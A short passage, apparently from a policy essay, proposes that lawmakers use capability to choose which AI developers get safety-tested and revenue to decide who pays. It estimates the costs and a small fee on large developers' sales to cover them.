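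Lawmakers could use capability to decide which developers get tested and revenue to decide which ones pay. If ten small developers a year each needed a $400,000 evaluation, about the cost of the tokens in one METR investigation, the public would pay $4 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning roughly $105 billion a year by August, so a fee on their sales could cover that amount at less than half a cent per $100. Small developers would still have to wait for the tests and fix whatever the evaluators found.
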